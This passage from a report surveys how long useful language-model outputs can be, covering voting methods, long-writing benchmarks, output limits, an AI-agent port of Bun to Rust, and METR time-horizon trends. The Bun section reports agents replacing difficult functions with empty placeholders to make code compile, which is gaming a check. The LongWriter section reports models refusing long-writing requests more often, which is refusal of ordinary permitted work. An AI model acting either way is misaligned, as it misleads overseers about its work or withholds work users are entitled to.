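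Mittal found that accuracy per step never returned to its earlier level after the first error. In 21% of runs, the model gave a reply that the software could not read as a valid action, and this fault was more frequent in longer runs. A program can detect such a reply immediately and ask for another, so this fault should be easy to fix. A wrong balance in a well-formed reply is harder to notice. Mittal recommends checking each step wherever there is an easy test, because checking only the final result catches errors too late.

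Recovery can also become rare after some failures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of confused behaviour and seldom recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with the context window filling up. An average recovery rate would be misleading because a model may recover from many small mistakes and then never recover from the next one.

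### A million steps with voting

The longest error-free result so far combines voting with very small steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but failed with slightly more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

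The MAKER system sends the model a separate request for every move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next request. The model never has to read a long history, and mistakes don't build up in its context and cause self-conditioning.

MAKER asks for several answers to each request and accepts one when it has three more votes than any other. If *p* is the chance that a single answer is right, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the chance that the right answer wins with a required lead of *K* votes is

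1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᴷ)

Suppose the model gets one step in 500 wrong on average. Without voting, it has a 50% chance of completing about 350 steps without an error. If the chosen answer at each step must lead by two votes, a million steps would still contain about four errors on average. If it must lead by three, the expected number of errors falls to 0.008, and the chance of completing all million steps without an error is about 99%.

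Voting also changes the doubling rule. When the winning answer must lead by *K* votes, the error rate after voting is roughly the original rate raised to the power *K*. With a required lead of three, halving the model's error rate therefore multiplies the achievable length by eight instead of two. Raising the required lead from three to four multiplies the length by about 500 in this example, with the same model.

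The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total cost of running the model grows as *s* × ln(*s*). Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the task about 2,000 times as expensive, compared with 1,000 times if the lead could stay the same. The 20-disk puzzle took more than three million replies because each move needed at least three.

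Asking the model for several moves per request would cost far more. Voting requires matching answers, and long answers seldom match exactly because they can differ in many places. Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula in which the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per request. Voting on whole reports or chapters has the same problem, because two good reports on the same subject will not have the same words.

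Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of steps to find the cheapest one that was reliable enough. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model. It made more errors per step than some more expensive models, but extra votes cost less than a better model. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, it never made an error at the same step in both, so its errors looked like random slips.

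In the full run, MAKER discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because very long replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding these replies had little effect on the average error rate. It helped mainly by reducing the number of steps at which the first two answers were both wrong, which happened more often than it would have with independent errors. One step took 18 rounds before an answer won, but the system completed all the moves without an error.

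The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Each position contains everything the model needs to find the next move, every move has one right answer, and a program can compare the answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the model had to carry out a plan but not make one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that splits up problems itself. They leave open whether important real problems can be split into steps this small.

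### Where voting breaks down

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied a similar method to another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and found that it failed after fewer than 200 moves. In this puzzle, two blocks of *n* coloured pieces on a line must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. As before, the request included the winning strategy, and the model made one move at a time.

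In the Towers of Hanoi, every step had a low error rate. In Checkers Jumping, most steps had an error rate near zero, but a few went wrong more than half the time. More votes could not fix those steps, because the wrong answer usually won. The table gives the share of puzzles that OpenAI's o4-mini solved. In the last column, the model could look ahead, as described below.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | Voting with lookahead |
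|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

When some steps are hard, success does not always fall steadily with length. GPT-5.2 with voting solved 20% of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, 100% with 14, none with 15 and 96% with 16. Success depended on whether a particular puzzle contained a position that the model handled badly. A curve fitted to the lengths at which the model succeeded would not have predicted the failure at 15.

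Different models also struggled with largely different steps, which suggests that the difficulty was not inherent to the steps. A vote among several models might therefore get past steps where a single model would fail. Pushkin and Abbé suggest such a vote but do not report testing it.

They tested another remedy, called lookahead. When the first answers disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves instead of one, both from the current position and from the one before. The program then takes a vote on the current move across all these predictions. If a move leads to a contradiction a few steps later, the model has a chance to correct it. For o4-mini, lookahead slightly lowered accuracy on the easy steps but raised it on the hardest ones. Splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces therefore has a drawback, because a model that works on a single step cannot detect a contradiction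 that appears later.

### Tests, tools and checkers

A checker that does not share the model's weaknesses can catch errors on hard steps as well as slips. For example, Lean, a program that checks formal mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects each step, so a model can go back after a rejection and try another. Miranda proposes comparing a model with and without such a checker, and argues that if recovery changes how success falls with length, the remedy for LeCun's problem is to add checkers rather than abandon autoregressive models.

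Lean's checker rejects invalid steps, so a model that often makes mistakes could still write very long proofs, provided it finds a valid step after enough attempts. However, the checker cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one the customer meant. Software tests are weaker still, because they catch an error only if it changes something that a test examines. For example, they miss a wrong sign in a tax rule if nobody wrote a test for that rule.

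Tools can also shorten the part of the work in which the model can make errors. Opus and Lawsen, whom Pushkin and Abbé cite, found that models which fail to write out the solution to a long puzzle can write a Python program that produces it. The program stays the same length however many moves the solution takes, so the number of key tokens stops growing. The same is true of the long list of sums if the model can use a calculator or run code. A forecast for such tasks has to specify whether the model may use tools, because with them the length of the output may hardly matter.

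In theory, a network of imperfect workers can also be highly reliable if they check one another. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which protect data on a noisy line, to groups of AI agents. It treats MAKER as an example of how small steps and repeated checks can bring the remaining error rate close to zero. The theory assumes sound checks, which may fail to give an answer but never approve a false one. It does not cover debates between models, where one may argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

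No program can check most long prose, so another model usually does it. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge each step that other models take when they use tools. The judging models often overlooked factual errors and broken rules, especially small ones in long texts. They also missed subtle faults in how an agent used its tools and had trouble telling useful exploration from wasted effort. On the longest quarter of the runs, a Gemini model without thinking became much worse at judging steps, while the version with thinking remained fairly stable.

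Some of the most important errors are the hardest to detect. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined agent runs of 20 to 200 steps in programming, computer use and science, in which people had marked the first mistake. The runs usually began to fail with a mistake in reasoning or planning, although other faults were more frequent. Such a mistake may produce no error message, because an agent can carry out a bad plan without any technical fault. The researchers used these runs to train a small model, Scout, to find the mistakes.

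Forecasters who rely on a model as checker should therefore measure *r* on long outputs rather than carry it over from short ones. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors in a text of 5,000 tokens but only half of those in a text of 50,000. It cuts the error rate by a factor of ten in the short text but only by a factor of two in the long one. A forecaster who used the 90% figure for both texts would overestimate the useful output length by up to a factor of five.

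## How long useful outputs are today

A projection needs a starting length. Developers don't publish one, so forecasters have to estimate it from tests of long writing and accounts of real projects. The estimate differs greatly between text that must be exactly right, such as a program, and text that only has to be coherent, such as a novel.

### Output limits since 2023

OpenAI's standard version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which the request and the answer had to share. Google's Gemini models later had an output limit of the same size. In *Clarification on Gemini Output Limit (8192 tokens) for API Access*, on Google's developer forum, pieterkuppens asked how to get more than 20,000 tokens and was told that the limit was the same however a customer accessed the model.

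Limits have risen considerably since then. Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 have limits of 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, respectively. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives 65,536 for that model, also from 2025. The third-party guide AI Toolbox lists the same limit for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster model from 2026. Google made a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, generally available in October 2026.

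| Model | Year | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | below 8,192, shared with the request |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 32,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 65,536 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2026 | 65,536 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2026 | 128,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 128,000 |

The output limit grew about sixteenfold in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every ten and a half months. This trend is a poor forecast of useful length, because the limit doesn't follow the quality of the model. Claude Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 4 but had half its output limit. Anthropic now sets the same limit for Claude Fable 5.2, which it recommends for demanding reasoning, and Claude Haiku 5.5, which it recommends for simple jobs such as sorting and extracting data.

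Anthropic's *Batch processing* suggests using the trial limit of 300,000 tokens for book-length drafts, technical documentation and large data extractions, and warns that one such output can take over an hour to generate. At the listed price for Claude Opus 5, 300,000 tokens cost $3.75. That is about 225,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would need fifteen hours to read. A failed draft is therefore cheap to discard, but a person may have to read for hours to discover the failure unless a program can check the output.

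Models also often stop well before the limit. One customer reported in *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k* that a Gemini model wrote only about 4,000 tokens, although Google's software listed the model's limit as 65,536. The cause may have been a faulty setup, but researchers had found the same behaviour in a controlled test two years earlier.

### Why models stopped at 2,000 words

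In 2024, leading models could read 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked four open and four commercial models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. Each model's longest output was around 2,000 words, or roughly 2,700 tokens. When asked for more than 10,000 words, the models wrote even less on average because they refused more often.

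The output limits didn't cause this, since no response reached one. Bai and colleagues suspected the example answers used in instruction tuning. They trained the same base model separately on three versions of the examples, which left out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, respectively. The resulting models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. Only 0.1% of the answers in the full set were longer than 2,000 words.

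The models had therefore learned to stop early. Their short outputs were not evidence that errors build up, and could not be used to estimate how long the models could have continued acceptably. This affects any forecast that extends a trend in output length, because a developer who adds long examples to the training data can make outputs several times longer within months, even if the error rate stays the same.

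Bai and colleagues first got longer texts from GPT-4o without retraining it. Their program, AgentWrite, prompts the model for a plan that gives the main point and word count of each paragraph. It then prompts the model to write the paragraphs one by one, and each prompt includes everything written so far. This raised GPT-4o's maximum output from about 2,000 words to about 20,000, or roughly 27,000 tokens.

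They collected 120 writing requests in English and Chinese, each with a required length, and scored the resulting texts on length and quality. The length score was 100 for an exact match and fell to zero for texts shorter than a third of the required length or longer than four times that length. GPT-4o rated the quality of each text on relevance, accuracy, coherence, clarity, depth and reading experience, and was told to ignore its length. The table gives the scores for requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words.

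| Method | Length score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, all paragraphs written at once | 87.3 | 80.9 |

GPT-4o alone scored 94.6 on quality for requests below 500 words, so writing much longer texts with AgentWrite lowered quality by only about seven points. The bottom row shows that quality fell when the model could not see the earlier paragraphs. Seeing them can also let earlier mistakes lead to new ones, but for these texts the benefit was larger. The long texts occasionally repeated a point or summarised too often.

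These scores indicate that the texts were coherent, but they are weak evidence of accuracy. GPT-4o was rating its own text, and it rated accuracy as one of six general impressions instead of counting false claims. A report with three false claims might score 87 points and still be useless to a lawyer who has to file it.

Bai and colleagues then used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long examples and added them to the training data of smaller models. The retrained models could write more than 10,000 words in a single response. Their best model, with nine billion parameters, scored higher on the test than much larger commercial ones, mainly because the commercial models still stopped early.

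### Later tests of long writing

Newer benchmarks score long texts against specific requirements, and their results are less encouraging. *LongWeave* (2025) includes tasks such as analysing sales reports and writing news articles from long source material under detailed guidelines. The best models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored nearly 60% at an output length of 1,000 tokens but around 40% at 8,000. Larger models generally did better, and the three smallest scored below 30% overall. Long outputs also got worse as the source material grew, so useful output length depends partly on how much the model has to read.

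The score gives partial credit, so a score of 60% does not mean that 60% of the texts were acceptable. If it did, a constant error rate would predict a success rate of only 1.7% at 8,000 tokens. With partial credit, the score can fall slowly even when almost no long text meets every requirement. Suppose a news article has ten requirements and the model meets each with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. Only 0.6% of its articles would meet all ten, but an editor who needs only six would accept most of them. The same model might therefore have a 50% length of well under 1,000 tokens for one customer and several thousand for another.

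*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) gave models each request five times and compared the results. Models often wrote much less than the instructions asked for, and the length varied from run to run. Most models wrote more in English, and their output length varied less. They also wrote longer and more consistent texts when the task had a fixed structure. The paper excluded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its quality comparison because the model's texts averaged only 176 words.

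No model produced outputs that were both very long and high-quality. On structured tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.6% with an average of 959 words, while LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long writing, averaged 6,320 words but scored only 32.6%. On unstructured tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 93.3% with 1,198 words, compared with 66.7% for LongWriter-8B. The gap was smaller on unstructured tasks, perhaps because free-form writing leaves more room for harmless deviations, but the two kinds of task were scored with different quality measures.

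The comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of the model, because LongWriter-8B is small and might have scored badly at 1,000 words too. A better test would have one model write the same kind of text at several lengths, as *LongWeave* does, and report how many texts at each length a customer would accept.

Like ambiguous requests, stopping early limits how reliable a model can be. A model that stops halfway through one contract in twenty cannot be more than 95% reliable, even if everything it writes is flawless. Software can detect some of these failures, such as a missing section, and ask the model to continue, but an essay that ends too soon is harder to recognise.

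Most of the models tested on these two benchmarks date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do considerably better.

### Thinking and the length of answers

Models began to write far more tokens when developers trained them to think before answering, but the answers did not grow in proportion. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared the total output of two Claude models on its benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20, so with thinking on it wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens as the older model. If the older model used 500 tokens on a problem, the newer one would use 10,000 to 30,000, even if the answer was one number.

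Thinking tokens shouldn't count as useful output, because a customer judges the answer. Counting them would imply that useful length had grown up to sixtyfold between two versions of a model. The thinking may also contain mistakes, which do no harm if the model corrects them before answering. Thinking can still lengthen useful output indirectly, by lowering the error rate in the text that follows.

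The amount of thinking needed for a given result can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, compares two OpenAI models on the same university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at a high thinking setting to solve about 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with 5 million at a low setting. The newer model's output was almost 90% shorter, which would also make it much cheaper per problem if the price per token was similar. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra to complete tasks in fewer tokens and with fewer retries.

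Thinking is also hard to measure from outside. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that the visible reasoning of OpenAI and Claude models did not get longer as the models thought more, which suggests that customers see only a summary. Providers' token counts for thinking were often unreliable.

Google's Gemini models, like OpenAI's, count thinking as output. In *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Rinkesh asked for help with a failing program. He was told that visible text could stop at about 5,862 tokens because thinking counted toward the model's limit of around 65,000, and that the program had to request the full limit explicitly. The results of a benchmark that leaves such settings at their defaults may reflect the settings rather than the model's abilities.

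### Half a million lines of code from many runs

The standard is much stricter for text that must be exactly right, so useful outputs on mechanical tasks are short. In tests by Hou and colleagues, 2025 models reached 50% accuracy at lengths of no more than a few hundred symbols. Yet in May 2026 a group of AI agents translated a program of more than half a million lines, and the result went into everyday use.

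The program, Bun, runs and tests software written in JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a programming language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's faults. Rust, another language, detects many such mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner supervised the translation of 535,496 lines in 11 days, using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it, so he is reporting on his own company's model.

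Sumner divided the work into stages. He spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other agents worked out when the program could release each piece of memory. After a trial with three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files in parallel. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

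According to Sumner, none of the code worked at this stage. The agents had been told not to run the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, because it was too slow for so many of them to use at once. When it finally ran, it reported about 16,000 errors, or eleven per translated file. The agents divided the errors among themselves, again with two reviewers per fix.

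The next step was to run Bun's existing tests, which worked for the Rust version without changes because they were written in a third language. On one operating system alone, there were more than 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. The translation eventually passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner checked that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

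About 50 automated workflows of this kind ran over the 11 days. Sumner watched them and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At first the agents undid one another's work in the shared files. Later, when they were told to make the code compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year for the same work. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

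After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. One involved a line of code that checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of a program. The Rust command that looked equivalent worked in the developers' test version but is left out of the version that customers receive, so the file never reached the list and a feature for web developers stopped working. All 19 have since been fixed.

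Willison (2026) independently checked part of the account by searching the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer. He found a Bun version number that had not been released and the names of 563 Rust files. This confirms that the translated program is in use but does not show how many faults it contains.

### What useful output length means for the port

The Rust version later had about 780,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, that is around 7.8 million tokens, about sixty times the output limit of a single response. The agents wrote 690 million tokens to produce it, including thinking, reviews and discarded code, so roughly one token in ninety ended up in the program.

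The individual pieces were much shorter. An average Zig file had about 370 lines, or 3,700 tokens, and an agent translating it had the original and the guide in its context. The original also left little doubt about what the program should do. Someone who asks for a new program of the same size has no original to copy and usually far fewer tests, and no comparable tests exist for reports or novels.

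A rough calculation shows the effect of the checks. The 16,000 compiler errors amount to about one per 490 tokens of the later program. If errors were independent, the 50% length for code that compiles without changes would be about 340 tokens. The 19 known regressions amount to one per 410,000 tokens, which gives a 50% length of about 280,000 tokens by the same formula.

The 340-token figure for unchecked code is probably too low, because compiler errors tend to cluster, and one wrong definition can produce dozens of messages. The second figure is probably too high, because it leaves out undiscovered faults. The two figures also count different kinds of fault. Even so, an estimate of useful code length that ignores compilers and tests could be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

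The port contained at least 19 new faults, so as a whole it failed by the strictest standard. It still met its owner's standard, because the faults were few and repairable and the new version also fixed 128 old ones. One project is not enough to estimate how often such attempts would succeed. Sumner did not expect this one to work at first, and developers are more likely to publish a detailed account of a port that succeeds than of one they abandon.

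### A starting length for the projection

No test has measured what share of long outputs from today's leading models customers would accept at each length. Forecasters therefore have no measured starting length, whether the standard is 50% acceptance or higher. They have to assume one and state which standard they used.

For reports and other prose that mainly has to be coherent, 3,000 to 30,000 tokens is a reasonable assumption for useful length at a 50% threshold. Models in 2024 wrote about 3,000 tokens without help, and GPT-4o wrote about 30,000 with a plan while keeping a high quality rating. Newer models may exceed this range, but the ratings came from a lenient judge, and a reader who checks every fact might put the useful length below 3,000 tokens.

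The length at a 99% threshold is too uncertain to give a useful range. If the error rate is constant, it would be 1/69 of the 50% length, or about 40 to 400 tokens. If errors become more frequent as the text grows, it would be about a quarter of the 50% length, as in the earlier example, or 750 to 7,500 tokens. Settling this would require people to check hundreds of long texts from one model.

For code, the starting length for a forecast depends mainly on how the code is checked. Without a compiler or tests, a few hundred to a few thousand tokens is a cautious assumption for code that has to work the first time. The Bun port reached millions of tokens, but it had a complete original to work from, a large test suite, several reviewers for every change and an engineer in charge, so its length would be the wrong starting point for a model writing alone.

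## The measured trend in task length

Nobody has recorded how the useful output length of language models changes from one generation to the next. The nearest long-running measurement is METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% time horizon rose about 200-fold. The fall in loss from pretraining accounts for only a small part of that rise.

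### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test suite of January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

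METR has no valid human completion times for some tasks, for example because too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that an expert's estimate replaces measured times for 29% of the tasks.

A model then attempts each task six times, with tools and within a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve describes the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and it assumes that every doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor:

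ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, and α and β are constants fitted to each model.

If a model has even odds of success on one-hour tasks, and each doubling of task length halves those odds, its odds are two to one at 30 minutes and four to one at 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon is therefore one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Ord quotes nearly the same figures, 59 and 15 minutes, from METR's original results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

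The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's success rate on a single task of that length can be far from 50%. METR's measurement at the time put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model will often fail again when it retries a task it has failed.

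A time horizon does not measure how long a model works. On tasks they complete, models are usually several times faster than people, partly because the models often write a program in one go and look up fewer things.

### From minutes to hours

The table's figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

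| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
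| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR reported in a 2025 paper that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Estimates of this doubling time have ranged from 196 to 212 days. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Growth has been faster in recent years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. The January 2026 table gives doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Later accounts of the chart give about four months. One is Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, task length doubled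 every 4.6 months on average.

In a year, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

Part of the acceleration comes from a change in the test tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older suite of 170 tasks, compared with 89 days on the new one. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

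In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would lower Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256, still well within its confidence interval.

#### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes tasks that the model fails. The January suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could not put a useful upper bound on its horizon. METR staff warned against relying on the estimate, and Lee quotes one of them, David Rein, calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

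METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model completed some tasks that take people roughly 16 hours. Its horizon could be anything from 16 hours to several times that, so we can infer little from it about whether growth has sped up or slowed since February.

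METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reports and essays require this kind of judgment, so the length of useful prose may grow more slowly than the trend on programming tasks suggests.

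#### How solid the growth rate is

The doubling time is more dependable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

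METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. If it did, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change as well.

### Constant and falling hazard rates

The 50% time horizon is one point on the curve of success rate against task length. A forecaster needs the shape of that curve to estimate the task length at 99% success, or the chance of success on a task ten times as long, but METR's data constrain the shape surprisingly little.

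#### Ord's half-life

In May 2025, Ord proposed the simplest pattern for how success rates fall with task length, a constant hazard rate for each minute of human working time. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The proposal treats a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. It uses LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens.

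The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, using one constant per model instead of two. It did not fit the results for people, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to 0.4% at 12 hours, or eight half-lives, but it was above 20%. (Ord's post gives the predicted rate as 6.25%, which is the value after four half-lives.) Ord suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the data might mix people of different ability.

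#### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's retraction

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is

exp(−(λ*t*)ᵏ)

The constant λ sets the general level of failure and *k* sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task continues if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1.

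Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model and for people. The human value was about 0.37, and the leading models clustered between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model's *k* was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra constant always fits at least as well. He gave about 0.6 as the typical value for models.

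The table shows what the shape does to the success rate when the 50% time horizon is the same in each case.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Models (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the 50% horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one makes failures less common on very long tasks but more common on short ones. This greatly shortens the horizon at strict success thresholds. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon is (ln(0.5)/ln(0.99)) to the power 1/*k*, which is about 69 with a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1) and about 1,160 with *k* = 0.6.

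A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with about ten minutes under a constant hazard rate. If *k* is 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the 50% horizon is about 110 times the 99% horizon, which would be six and a half minutes for this model.

#### Two curves that fit equally well

METR's logistic curve, which statisticians call log-logistic because it uses the logarithm of time, fits the data as well as the Weibull. Hamilton compared the two curves on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the data lie. But by Ord's comparison, the log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull's, or about 12 minutes instead of 37 seconds in the same example.

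Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimated that testers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to distinguish the curves at failure rates around 0.01%. A few faulty tasks could change the measured 99% horizon, which is one reason METR doesn't publish it.

Results on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, show the same ambiguity. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted exponential and logistic curves to models' results on the puzzles. Both curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the logistic curve as a convenient summary and makes no claim about how a model's reasoning fails.

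A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a curve with a low *k* even if the hazard rate never falls within any task. Hamilton took the low values as a sign that models overcome problems as they work, but Zhao's test, described earlier, found no evidence that the hazard rate falls within tasks. A forecaster can use *k* = 0.6 to estimate how a model will do on a varied set of tasks, but it is not a reason to expect fewer mistakes in the last chapter of a long text than in the first.

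#### Where the progress came from

Hamilton found no clear link between *k* and the size or ability of a model. Better models had a lower λ, so their curves had roughly the same shape as those of older models but stretched over longer tasks. When that happens, the horizons at all thresholds grow by the same factor. METR's original data fit this pattern, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213.

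Nguyen and Fithian provide separate support. They compared METR's method, which gives each model's logistic curve its own steepness, with one that uses the same steepness for all models. The shared-steepness method predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

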